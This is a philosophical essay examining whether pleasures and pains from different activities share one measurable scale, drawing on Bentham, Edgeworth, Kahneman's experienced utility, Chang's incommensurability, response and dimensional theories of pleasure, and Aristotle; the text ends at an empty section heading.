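# Can feelings from different activities be placed on one scale of value?

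## What the question asks

Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether the feelings people have during different activities can all be placed on one scale, and about whether a place on that scale would show how much an activity is worth. These feelings can seem quite different, even within one day. A person may be so absorbed in her morning's work that she hardly notices feeling anything. Her run hurts and then exhilarates her, dinner with friends is warm and noisy, and she feels both tenderness and dread during an hour with a sick parent.

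Suppose she says that the dinner felt twice as good as the run. People would normally understand her to mean that she liked the dinner a lot more. But if the remark is literally true, the run and the dinner contained different amounts of the same thing, that thing comes in units, and there is a point at which a person has none of it. "Good" is also ambiguous. She may mean that the dinner was more pleasant or that it was a better way to spend two hours, and she could believe one without the other.

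### Emotion, affect and valence

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes emotions as typically felt experiences, often with strong motivations, that arise from things that concern a person, such as dangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She judges the bear dangerous, her heart speeds up, her jaw drops, her attention narrows, she wants to flee, and all this feels unpleasant. Theorists mostly agree that a typical emotion has these components, but they disagree about which are essential and have reached no consensus on a definition.

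Emotions are usually about something, as the hiker's fear is about the bear. Moods last longer and need not be about anything. "Affect" covers both. The 2024 review *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* uses it for the emotion or mood a person feels at a given moment, pleasant or unpleasant. According to *Conscious experience and emotion* (2026), a person is always in some such state, even if it is a neutral one. On that view, the absorbed morning has an affect too, though a faint one. *Feelings are Messy* (2024), however, lists bittersweetness, longing and reports of "feeling nothing" among the states that researchers neglect because they are hard to place on a line from pleasant to unpleasant.

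The scale is valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, leaving aside everything else about it. Walle and Dukes (2023), in *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence*, point to a standard set of photographs that psychologists use to provoke feelings, each with an average valence rating from 1 to 9. A picture of a dead body pulled through a street is rated 1.98, and a picture of a vomit-filled toilet is rated 1.89. Walle and Dukes take the near-tie as a sign of how little valence tells us about the quality of an emotion. They are right that horror and disgust are different experiences, but a measure of one property always ignores the others, so the near-tie is not a fault in the measure.

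A bigger difficulty is that specialists use the word "valence" in several ways. Walle and Dukes informally surveyed 175 people, recruited mainly through journals and societies for the study of emotion. When asked to pick one of five descriptions of valence, 79% chose "a subjective feeling of good or bad". But when the same people rated each description out of 100, two others averaged about 40 each. One defined valence by whether something fits or frustrates a person's goals, and the other defined it as a tendency to approach or avoid. The majority's sense is the relevant one for the runner's remark, since she is talking about how the dinner felt.

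### What "twice as good" would require

Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. An ordinal scale gives only an order. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). A mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4, but the numbers don't measure how much harder. Any other numbers that kept the minerals in the same order would work equally well.

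An interval scale also gives the size of differences. In Celsius, the rise from 20 to 40 degrees is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and it is still twice in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* introduces the subject with the error of calling an object at 60 degrees Celsius twice as hot as one at 30. This is an error because zero on the Celsius scale is an arbitrary point. In Fahrenheit, the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6.

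Saying that one thing is "twice" another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whether we use metres or inches. Temperature also has a ratio scale, the Kelvin scale, on which an object at 60 degrees Celsius is only about a tenth hotter than one at 30. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, meaning that they give the size of differences as well as an order.

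Now suppose the runner rates the episodes of her day from 1 to 7, giving the run a 4 and the dinner a 6. If her ratings are merely ordinal, we can conclude only that she enjoyed the dinner more. Comparing averages also becomes unsafe. Say Monday had episodes rated 1 and 7, averaging 4, while Tuesday had episodes rated 3 and 4, averaging 3.5. Monday looks better. But if the true spacing of her feelings puts the "3" at 5 and the "4" at 6, and leaves 1 and 7 in place, the order of the ratings is unchanged and Tuesday has the higher average, 5.5 to 4. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and, strictly, should not be averaged. He also conceded that averaging them often led to fruitful results and that outlawing it would probably do no good.

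When Stevens wrote, scientists disagreed about whether any sensation could be measured on a ratio scale. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated the measurement of sensation for seven years, later using a loudness scale that Stevens had helped devise as its test case. Its 19 members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. One member held that a numerical law of sensation was meaningless until someone explained what it would mean to add sensations. The physicist Norman Campbell similarly objected that sensations cannot be laid end to end as rods can. Stevens replied that not all measurement is based on physical addition. Listeners can judge the ratio between the loudness of two tones, and if a consistent rule turns those judgments into numbers, the result is a ratio scale.

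He may have been right about loudness, but the method is harder to apply to a dinner, because an experimenter can't repeat an evening with friends the way they can replay a tone, to the same listener or to a hundred others. Pleasantness has a plausible zero, the point where a feeling is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. But without equal steps, a zero isn't enough to establish that one feeling is twice as pleasant as another. And if the hour at the bedside falls below zero, it can't be described as a positive fraction of the dinner's pleasantness.

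### Comparing without measuring

A person can say much of what she might want to say about her day without a unit of value. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two items incommensurable when no cardinal unit can represent the value of both. She calls them incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them, such as better, worse or equally good, to which she adds a fourth, "on a par". Incommensurability is the older idea and comes from Greek geometry. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains, Greek mathematicians could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but without irrational numbers they had no common measure to state exactly how much longer.

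It may be possible to rank values without measuring them. In the 1997 essay *Introduction*, Chang remarks that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Someone deciding whether to spend a bonus on a new car or give it to Oxfam may be sure that the gift is morally better but have no unit that measures the moral worth of both. Measurement requires a fact about how much better one option is, which ranking does not, and there may be no such fact. Two things that can be measured on one cardinal scale can always be compared, however. Some writers, such as Joseph Raz, use "incommensurable" for what Chang calls "incomparable", so a claim that friendship and work are incommensurable may mean either that no common unit measures them or that they cannot be compared at all.

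A comparison needs a respect in which to compare things, which Chang calls the covering value. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball in length or in mass, but it cannot simply be greater. Philosophy may be better than the children's game of pushpin for gaining understanding and worse for relaxation, so the question of which is better can't be answered until someone specifies the respect. In the runner's day, the dinner beats the hour with her parent if the covering value is enjoyment, but the order probably reverses if it is the fulfilment of obligations. *Levels of Valence* (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013) gives the everyday examples of reading Facebook at work, which is pleasant but gets in the way of one's goals, and proofreading an article, which is unpleasant but serves them.

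A covering value has to apply to both items, or the comparison fails for a trivial reason. Rotten eggs and the number nine cannot be compared in tastiness, because numbers are not the kind of thing that could have a taste. On Chang's account, lamps are that kind of thing, but they happen not to be tasty. The bedside hour is like the lamp. It may score badly for enjoyment, but it is the kind of thing a person could enjoy or fail to enjoy, so even a low score places it on the scale.

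It also matters whether one compares kinds of activity or particular stretches of them. Chang asks what would add more to the well-being of a woman named Mary. The happiness of a good romantic relationship would add more than the pleasure of her favourite dessert, but the best meal of her life would add more than the small happiness of birthday greetings from a distant acquaintance. So a judgment that happiness contributes more to a good life than the pleasures of eating, if it is true at all, has to summarise many particular comparisons that do not all favour happiness. "Friends are better than exercise" is a claim of this sort. It is much easier to settle whether tonight's dinner was better than this afternoon's run, and someone can know that without having any view about friends and exercise in general.

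### Three questions

These distinctions split the original question into three questions, and people often argue about one question using evidence that is relevant to another.

The issue is whether all feelings vary along some shared dimension, as all bodies vary in mass. They could do so while also differing in many other ways, so research on the number of emotional dimensions can mislead here. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that used the same 2,185 short videos. One found 27 dimensions of emotion, and the other, by two of the paper's own authors, found three. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to method. The larger count includes every distinction that people draw reliably, however small, while the smaller count includes only the dimensions that account for most of the variation in ratings. Valence is one of the three,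 and along with arousal (how energised or calm a person feels) it is perhaps the dimension on which theories of emotion agree most. A more serious doubt is whether valence is itself a single dimension. Some psychologists treat pleasantness and unpleasantness as two separate quantities that can both be high at once, as they seem to be at the bedside. In that case each feeling has two values, and ranking all feelings from best to worst requires a rule for weighing one against the other.

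People's reports of their feelings might not fit on one scale, even if the feelings themselves share a dimension. Two friends at the dinner may enjoy it equally, but one may write 7 while the other writes 5 because she saves 7 for weddings. The runner may give her run a 6 because it went well compared with her other runs. Thermometers once raised the same difficulty. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out in 1896 that different fluids expand at different rates as they warm, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal steps on another. He concluded that there was no fact about which steps were truly equal until somebody chose a standard fluid by convention. Anyone who averages happiness ratings has made a choice of this kind, knowingly or not. Even reports that did fit on one scale would not prove that the feelings share a dimension, since people can combine several unlike things into a single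 number when asked for one. Shuman and colleagues propose that the mind does something like this whenever a person has to choose, combining qualitatively different kinds of positive and negative evaluation into one summary valence, a "common currency" for weighing options against each other.

The disputed claim is that an activity's place on the scale settles how much the activity is worth altogether. Imagine a meter that measures pleasantness perfectly across activities and people. It gives a high reading when a man gloats over a rival's disgrace. As Walle and Dukes note, schadenfreude may feel good and be morally wrong, and the meter does not measure wrongness. The reading may stay low for the whole hour the daughter spends at the bedside, but few people would infer that she should have stayed at dinner. If the covering value is enjoyment, the reading does settle the comparison, but only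 because the meter measures enjoyment.

Philosophers and scientists have given three main answers to this question. The first, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham and the economist Francis Edgeworth, is that all feelings contain some amount of a single quantity, pleasantness, which could in principle be measured in a common unit. The second is that no such scale exists, because the pleasure of an activity is part of that activity and cannot be separated from it and weighed against the pleasure of another. The third is that people can compare activities in specified respects without a common unit.

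## The case for one scale of pleasant and unpleasant feeling

People who think that all feelings share one quantity, pleasantness, can start from comparisons that everyone makes. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, gives the example that eating bread is less pleasurable than eating cookies and more pleasurable than eating flour. A single activity can also become less pleasant as it continues. The first four slices of bread are pleasant, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and past the seventh the eating becomes painful. Children can tell which experiences are pleasures without being taught a rule. It would be odd for people to find these judgments so easy if pleasures had nothing in common.

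Biology gives another reason. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, describe pleasure as a "go" signal that keeps an animal doing something useful, such as eating sweet food, and pain as a "stop" signal that makes it take its weight off a wounded foot. An animal often has to choose between needs as different as food and warmth, and the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure is the common currency for these choices. Bentham and Edgeworth made the bolder claim that pleasure and pain come in amounts that can be added up, but a signal can be stronger or weaker without coming in such amounts.

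### Bentham's sum and Edgeworth's integral

*An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (Bentham, 1789) lists seven circumstances that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less. Four apply to one person's feeling taken by itself: how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Fecundity is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow it, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. Extent is the number of people who feel it. To judge an act, one adds up the values of the pleasures it gives each person, subtracts those of the pains, and then combines the balances of everyone affected.

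Moen notes that only two items on this list, intensity and duration, belong to the feeling itself. A clock can measure duration, but the scheme also needs a measure of intensity, and Bentham offers none. To show that his procedure matches ordinary practice, he observes that an estate is worth more the longer the owner will have it, the more certain he is to get it and the sooner it will be his. But he admits that people never think about the intensity of the pleasures the land will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it.

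In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth tried to supply a unit for measuring pleasure. He took as an axiom that all pleasures are commensurable, so that some amount of one sort felt by one being equals some amount of another sort felt by another. His unit was the just-perceivable increment, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, an idea he took from Gustav Fechner's experiments on sensation. Suppose the pleasure of a runner's dinner is six noticeable steps above zero and the pleasure of her run is three. Then one hour of the dinner counts for as much as two hours of the run. The greatest possible happiness is the largest value of ∫∫∫ dp dt dn, which adds up small increments of pleasure (dp) over instants of time (dt) and over sentient individuals (dn).

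Two years later he imagined an instrument to go with the formula. It would trace a person's pleasure as a continuous curve, and her happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line.

Edgeworth argued that every noticeable step in pleasure should count as equal. If someone preferred one step to another, he reasoned, the preferred step would have to be more pleasant, and so would really contain at least two noticeable steps. He was assuming that the amount of pleasure in a step is the same as the number of noticeable steps in it. But someone might notice changes in mild pleasures more easily than changes in strong ones, and then a single step near the top of the scale would be a bigger increase than one near the bottom. Stevens came to reject the same assumption for loudness. Edgeworth offered his principles as practical axioms and did not claim to have proved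 them.

### When a total is a sum of moments

More than a century later, Kahneman and colleagues asked what would have to be true for the area under Edgeworth's curve to be the right total. They distinguished experienced utility, the pleasantness of an experience while a person lives it, from decision utility, the weight the person gives an outcome when choosing. In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which shocks him when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and anyone who inferred his experience from his choices would conclude that the two were equally good.

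Their starting point is instant utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels at a given moment. A record of it over time is a utility profile. They assume that someone can rank any two moments and can recognise a neutral one, and they assume nothing about the size of the gaps between ranks. They then set three conditions on the total:

1. Adding a neutral stretch to a profile leaves its total unchanged. If the runner also spends ten minutes in a waiting room, feeling neither good nor bad, her day is no better or worse for it.
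2. Making a moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one stretch with another that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

Given a technical continuity assumption, they prove that these conditions hold exactly when profiles can be ranked by an integral, ∫v(u(t)) dt. Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v assigns a value to each level of instant utility, with zero for neutral moments.

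The theorem requires only rankings and a zero, yet it yields a ratio scale because time provides the extra information. Suppose two hours at the level of the run have the same total as one hour at the level of the dinner. Then v must be twice as high for the dinner's level as for the run's, and saying the dinner felt "twice as good" can be literally true. If the momentary ratings already have equal steps, v is unnecessary and the total is the area under the curve, as Edgeworth thought.

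The order of moments therefore makes no difference to the total, which depends only on how long a person spends at each level. A day that starts with a quarrel and ends with a reconciliation has the same total as a day that runs the other way, if both contain the same levels for the same lengths of time. Many people would prefer the day that improves. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that relief after a quarrel is pleasant, so the two days would not contain the same levels. They say something similar about choosing between a strenuous walk and a book on a free afternoon. Which is better depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer, but that difference will show up in how the walk feels.

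This reply works only if the momentary reading captures every such effect. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that it may be hard to find experiences that can be measured this completely and are also independent of any others added to them. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also finds philosophical problems with the independence condition and neutrality about time. Still, someone who prefers the improving day even after all the relief is counted seems to care about something besides how the moments feel. Her preference is a better argument against measuring how good a day is by the sum of its moments than against the scale itself.

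Long durations pose a deeper threat to a single scale. In *Hedonic Value* (1998), Rachels accepts that experiences are pleasant or unpleasant in their own nature, but denies that "hedonically better than" is transitive. Arguments of this kind usually go by small steps. A year of agony seems better than two years of very slightly milder pain, which in turn seems better than four years of pain that is slightly milder again. After enough steps the pain is a faint headache that lasts for thousands of years, and many people would choose the headache over the year of agony. These judgments form a circle, so if they are all right, no set of numbers can represent them, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. Kahneman and colleagues rule out such circles by assuming that totals form an order. Anyone who defends adding up feeling over time has to say that the headache is worse than the year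 of agony. That isn't absurd, since nobody can picture a headache that long well enough to put much trust in the intuition that it is better.

Memory alone is a poor source for the trade-offs between intensity and duration. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people put a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. Their memories reflected an average of the worst moment and the end, and duration had almost no effect. The same was true of colonoscopy patients, whose overall ratings of the procedure had a correlation of only 0.03 with its length. Yet when people compare hypothetical records of pain side by side, they almost always choose the one with less pain. So the judgments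 that fix v would have to come from careful comparison of whole profiles.

The colonoscopy study also contains some of the better evidence that a common scale exists. Observers estimated some patients' discomfort once a minute, and the average of the observers' worst and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. That is impressive agreement between people, but it covers only one kind of discomfort, and comparing different kinds is harder.

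### The objection that pleasures do not feel alike

According to the heterogeneity objection, the quantity that Edgeworth's curve is supposed to record does not exist. If all pleasures lie on one scale, the argument goes, they must share a property that comes in degrees. Pleasantness is a matter of how an experience feels, so that property must be something felt. But on this view, we find no such shared feeling when we compare different pleasures.

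Moen collects the classic comparisons between pleasures. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates says that a madman and a sober man both feel pleasure, the sober man from his sobriety, but that only a fool would call the two pleasures alike. Derek Parfit compares the pleasures of quenching a strong thirst, hearing music, knowing that one's child is happy, reading a tragedy and solving a problem, and finds no distinctive quality that they share. Fred Feldman contrasts the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day. In *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, Sizer (2013) finds the same difficulty within taste alone, comparing ice cream, a good cabernet and a mouthful of chili that makes the eyes water. Unpleasant feelings vary just as much, as grief and the pain of a bee sting show. The argument against a single scale is that if introspection finds no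 quality common to these feelings, there is no common quantity to measure.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to keep the scale has to reject an earlier step in the argument. They can insist that pleasures do have a feeling in common, say that pleasures share a response to feelings rather than a feeling, or say that people have been looking for the wrong sort of common quality.

### A feeling that all pleasures contain

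The philosopher G. E. Moore held that pleasure is one definite feeling, the same in all its kinds and degrees. Moen reads Bentham in a similar way, although Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, is not sure that Bentham held this view. On this view, every pleasant experience combines a sensation, such as a taste, warmth or a sound, with the amount of pleasure it produces. The sensation differs from case to case, but the pleasure is always the same kind of feeling. The mind is like a thermometer, which measures the heat from sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes on one scale.

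This view fits experience badly, though it would provide exactly what Edgeworth needed. In an example Moen borrows from Rachels, you jam your finger and notice one thing, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation there and then a general drop in your level of pleasure. The philosopher William Alston argued that if pleasure were a separate feeling, an intense pleasure should draw attention away from the activity that causes it, but people usually become more absorbed in what they are enjoying. Moen also says that if you eat chocolate while pinching a finger, and both feelings are mild, you can feel the pleasure and the pain together, in different places. This is puzzling if the mind has only one overall level of pleasure.

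Aaron Smuts has a more cautious version, on which pleasures share only the fact that they feel good, and this cannot be analysed further. Sizer calls the suggestion both frustrating and intriguing. It is hard to refute, but someone who has looked inward and found no common quality is unlikely to change her mind on hearing that the quality is "feeling good". A defender may answer, correctly, that introspection is unreliable and can miss a real quality. But introspection was also the main reason for believing in the quality.

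### Wanting the feeling you have

Henry Sidgwick could not find a common feeling in all pleasures either, only a relation to desire. He defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it at least implicitly apprehends as desirable. Parfit also rejected a common feeling because pleasures are so varied, but he thought that pleasures are greater the more people want them while having them. Moen calls such views response theory. A person can want warmth, beer and proofs more or less strongly, however little they resemble each other.

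Heathwood gives the most exact version, for pleasures of sensation. A sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it desires, at that time and for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring. A man who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't a pleasure because he doesn't want it for its own sake. Someone who loved a sugary cereal as a child may long to taste it again and then find it far too sweet. That taste isn't a pleasure either, because she wanted a taste of that kind but doesn't want the one she is getting. A pleasant surprise does count as a pleasure, because the desire need not exist before the sensation arrives.

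Heathwood adds that this theory explains why pleasant and unpleasant feelings are opposites, which a theory of felt qualities leaves unexplained. The sounds of a piano note and a banjo note are both felt qualities, but neither has an opposite. Wanting a sensation to occur is the opposite of wanting it not to occur, and Heathwood thinks the strengths of these desires can be compared. If so, a pleasure today could be as pleasant as yesterday's pain was unpleasant.

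Moen objects that this gets the explanation backwards, since people want pancakes because pancakes taste good. If tasting good consists in being wanted, "I want them because they are pleasant" means only "I want them because I want them". Heathwood replies that such a sentence is normally about the future. On his reading, I want to taste the beer because I will want its taste while I am tasting it, which is informative. But he concedes that once the beer is in one's mouth, his theory makes the taste pleasant because one wants it, and that this is the less intuitive answer. He thinks this drawback is reasonable to accept because the theory explains what unlike pleasures have in common. If another theory can explain that without the drawback, his case is much weaker.

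Moen's other main objection is that response theory makes it a necessary truth that people want every pleasure and are averse to every pain. He thinks people can feel a mild pleasure without wanting it to continue, and he mentions masochism as a case of pain without aversion. The point about continuing is not a problem for Heathwood, who requires only that one want the sensation to be occurring now. A dieter who wishes she weren't enjoying the cake is not a counterexample either, since she may want the taste for its own sake but want even more to keep to her diet. Cases in which there seems to be no desire at all are harder to explain. Sizer describes people so absorbed in a painting or a logic puzzle that they are unlikely to form any attitude to the experience, and the runner's absorbed morning may have been like this. Heathwood can say that by "desire" he means only being in favour of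 something, which need not involve a thought. But the less this favouring involves, the harder it is to distinguish from simply finding the experience pleasant, and Sizer remarks that the two kinds of theory then start to merge.

Moen also complains that response theory merges two theories of well-being, one about pleasure and one about satisfied desire. Heathwood counts a very similar result as an attraction of his view, so this objection will persuade only people who already think the two theories differ.

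### Loudness and pleasantness

Dimensionalism, the theory Moen prefers, avoids both the extra feeling and the extra desire. It holds that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a dimension along which experiences vary. In 1930, C. D. Broad wrote of a "hedonic tone" that belongs to experiences which always have other qualities as well. Karl Duncker argued that the pleasure of drinking wine is in the taste, not caused by it. Shelly Kagan compared pleasantness to the volume of sounds. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's chirp are very different, and the symphony's loudness is not one of its parts, but all three have a volume by which a listener can rank them.

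If pleasantness is like this, the comparison of sunbathing with beer proves little, because the two experiences can feel different as wholes and still share a dimension, just as rain and a symphony sound different but both have a volume. The theory also fits the jammed finger, because the unpleasantness is an aspect of the sensation in the finger. The chocolate can be pleasant while the pinch is unpleasant, as two sounds can have different volumes at once. The theory also explains how someone can hate coffee as a child and like it as an adult, even if the flavour stays the same, since one flavour can have different tones at different times.

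Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, does not think the analogy answers the objection. Loud sounds do form a kind, he says, because they share a property, volume, that people can find by attending to their experience. Someone asked to group sounds by volume will put a loud bell with a loud horn because she can hear how loud each one is. The objection was that people find no such shared property when they attend to their pleasures, and calling the missing property a "dimension" does not help them find it.

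I think Kagan's comparison shows that feelings can't be assumed to have nothing in common just because they feel very different, but Crisp is right that it gives no reason to believe in a common dimension of pleasure. The ranking of bread, cookies and flour gives some reason, but it covers only foods. People also readily say that a good dinner was more pleasant than a dull meeting, which would be surprising if pleasantness were a different thing in each. They find it much harder to say whether drinking a cold beer was more pleasant than solving a problem. A dimensionalist can explain this by the difficulty of holding both experiences in mind at once, while an opponent will say that there is no fact about which was more pleasant.

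Moen also offers an evolutionary argument, which he calls speculative. Consciousness could have helped animals survive only by guiding what they did, and it could have guided them only if experiences felt pleasant or unpleasant. If so, pleasantness would be as old as consciousness. This makes it more likely that very different experiences have pleasantness in common. But it doesn't show that evolution produced a single scale of pleasantness, because separate systems for food, danger and company could each have produced their own kind of pleasant and unpleasant feeling.

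### Core affect and mixed feelings

The best-known similar theory in psychology is James Russell's theory of core affect. Russell holds that a person is at every moment in a simple affective state with two values, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal. Core affect is one part of an emotion such as fear, which includes much else. Moen gives each experience its own tone, so the chocolate and the pinch can have different ones, whereas Russell gives the whole person a single valence at any moment.

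Kahneman and colleagues need something like Russell's version, because their profile assigns one level of instant utility to each moment. If the chocolate is at +2 and the pinch is at −2 at the same moment, the two must be combined into one level, and dimensionalism alone doesn't include a rule for doing that.

But a single position should be impossible if people can feel good and bad at once. Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and John Cacioppo tested this in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (2001). They questioned people going into or coming out of *Life Is Beautiful*, a film in which a father uses jokes and games to protect his son in a concentration camp. Among those going in, 10% said they felt both happy and sad, compared with 44% of those coming out. They also found many students with mixed feelings on the day they moved out of their dormitories and on the day they graduated,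 while on ordinary days most people reported one feeling or the other. In a later experiment, Larsen and McGraw had viewers hold down one button whenever they felt happy and another whenever they felt sad, and viewers sometimes held down both at once.

Defenders of Russell's view can reply that people may alternate quickly between the two feelings and report them as simultaneous. The buttons make this less likely but do not exclude it, since feelings may change faster than people can move their fingers. A stronger reply is that "happy" and "sad" name whole emotions, not positions on the line from pleasant to unpleasant. Someone leaving the cinema may judge that the father's love was beautiful and his death was terrible, and use both words, while she herself is in a single, mildly unpleasant state. Russell distinguishes how a person feels from how pleasant or unpleasant she perceives something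 else to be, and she can easily perceive one thing as lovely and another as dreadful.

In 1999, he and James Carroll also showed why some evidence for two separate dimensions is weaker than it looks. Suppose that feelings lie on one line and are spread around neutral in a bell curve. Researchers ask people to rate pleasantness and unpleasantness separately, and anyone on the pleasant side correctly gives zero for unpleasantness, and vice versa. The two ratings would then have a correlation of about −0.47 rather than −1, because people who all give zero on one rating still differ on the other. A modest negative correlation is therefore what we should expect if feelings lie on a single line. The single line would be in doubt only if people truthfully gave both ratings above zero for the same moment.

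Larsen and colleagues' findings come close to showing that, but they asked about happiness and sadness, which Russell can accept occur together. The chocolate and the pinched finger are harder for him, because both feelings are sensations, and "pleasant" and "unpleasant" apply to them directly. It seems to me that a single position on the scale may summarize most ordinary moments well, but not an hour like the daughter's at the bedside, when she feels both tenderness and dread. Such an hour can still be placed on a scale of overall pleasantness, but only after someone decides how much tenderness makes up for how much dread.

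### The missing unit and zero

Even if every feeling lies on one dimension, this shows only that feelings can be ranked, not that they come in units. Moen says that dimensions by their nature involve more and less, and so allow pleasures to be measured against each other. But hardness also involves more and less, and the Mohs scale only ranks minerals, without measuring how much harder one is than another.

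Where zero falls on the scale affects comparisons between activities of different lengths. Suppose the runner rates a two-hour dinner 6 and a one-hour swim 7, and that her ratings have equal steps. If her neutral point is 4, the dinner comes to 2 × 2 = 4 and the swim to 3 × 1 = 3, so the dinner has the higher total. But if she is a generous rater whose true neutral point is 5.5, the dinner comes to 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the swim to 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the swim has the higher total even though her ratings are the same.

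Kahneman and colleagues are optimistic about finding the zero. They compare it to the point at which something feels neither hot nor cold. A person who puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, will eventually report that both hands feel the same, neither hot nor cold. They say the neutral feeling is constant even though what produces it varies. Moen is less sure, and doubts that there is a clear difference between an experience at zero and one that isn't on the scale at all, such as seeing a blue dot. That difference might not matter when adding up a day's feelings, since either kind of moment could contribute nothing. But it would still matter if people mistook faint pleasure for neutrality, because a faint pleasure that lasts all morning adds up.

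Kahneman and colleagues think that pleasure and distress differ in quality, as hot and cold do, and that the line from one to the other is two scales joined at the neutral point. Joining them there doesn't settle how much pleasure offsets a given amount of distress. If an outing has one hour of pleasure and three of discomfort, their formula makes it good overall only if the pleasure was on average more than three times as strong as the discomfort. That comparison has no meaning until the two scales have a common unit.

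Proposals for the unit differ. Edgeworth counts noticeable steps. Kahneman and colleagues' theorem derives the unit from how much extra time at a lower level would make up for less time at a higher one. Crisp suggests defining it as a minute of some experience that a person prefers to nothing with a certain strength. These methods could disagree even if the feelings share a dimension. The dinner might be twice as pleasant as the run by one method and three times as pleasant by another, and the runner would then need a reason to trust one method over the other before she could say how much better her dinner had felt.

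## The case that feelings belong to their activities

All the proposed units require that a person be able to separate the pleasure of a dinner from the dinner and compare it with the pleasure of a run. A tradition that begins with Aristotle holds that this is impossible, because the pleasure of talking with friends is an aspect of the talking and the pleasure of running is an aspect of the running. This view would explain why people who look inward for a feeling common to all pleasures often report finding none.

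### Aristotle on proper pleasures

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that pleasures differ in kind because activities do. The argument depends on his view of what pleasure is, which Strohl illustrates in *Aristotle on the Heterogeneity of Pleasure* with a mountain he can see from his office window. Most days he sees it without pleasure, but now and then, when he is in an appreciative mood and the light is golden, he suddenly sees it perfectly. On Strohl's reading of Aristotle, an activity is perfect when a capacity in good condition meets an object that suits it, and pleasure is that perfection rather than a further feeling that the activity produces.

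Aristotle's first argument relies on the definition of pleasure as the perfection of an activity. In Strohl's illustration, a perfect bed is supportive and soft while a perfect blender is fast and quiet, so their perfections differ in kind. The perfections of listening and thinking also differ in kind, so if the definition is right, their pleasures do too. The argument is valid, but it will persuade only people who already accept the definition.

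His other two arguments start from ordinary observation. People who enjoy geometry grasp its propositions better and become geometers, and people who love music or building improve in the same way. Each activity has a "proper" pleasure that strengthens it. Strohl describes reading a good book after his morning coffee. Because he enjoys it, he concentrates harder and notices more, which makes him enjoy it more. The pleasure of reading improves his reading but not his ability to taste fruit.

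Pleasure from one activity interferes with others. Flute lovers can't follow a discussion once they overhear someone playing, and theatregoers eat the most sweets when the acting is bad. Aristotle says that pleasure from another activity has roughly the same effect as pain from the activity itself, since someone who finds writing painful also stops writing. Strohl argues that if the flute and the discussion gave the same feeling of pleasure, nothing would explain why that feeling helps people listen to the flute but stops them following the discussion.

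But limited attention would explain it, because a listener who gives more attention to the flute has less left for the discussion, whatever the two pleasures are like. Strohl considers a related reply, that the listener has two instances of one feeling, each tied to its own activity. He finds this bizarre, because someone who is nervous about both a talk and a blood test doesn't feel nervous twice over. But nervousness may be a poor model, since a person with a toothache and a sore foot has two pains at once.

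Aristotle's description of the contest between activities also helps defenders of a single scale. He says that the more pleasant activity drives out the other, and does so all the more if it is much more pleasant. So flute-playing and discussion can be ranked by pleasantness, and the gap between them can be large or small, which is close to what those defenders believe.

Aristotle does rank pleasures. He says that sight is purer than touch, and that hearing and smell are purer than taste. He holds that their pleasures are superior in the same way, and that the pleasures of thought are superior to them all. Strohl traces the idea to Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates says that a small portion of pure white is whiter than a larger quantity of impure white. Adding more impure white doesn't make it whiter. On Strohl's reading, no amount of pleasure from touch would be as pleasant as a few minutes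 of excellent theoretical study.

Aristotle ranks pleasures by the standard of the good person, which is odd if the question is how activities feel to the people who do them. In his view, what the good person enjoys is really pleasant, and disgraceful pleasures are pleasant only to people with corrupted taste. If an ordinary man says that his hot bath felt better than an hour of geometry, Aristotle can reply that geometry would have felt better to someone in better condition, but that doesn't show the man is wrong about how they felt to him.

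### Enjoyment as a way of attending

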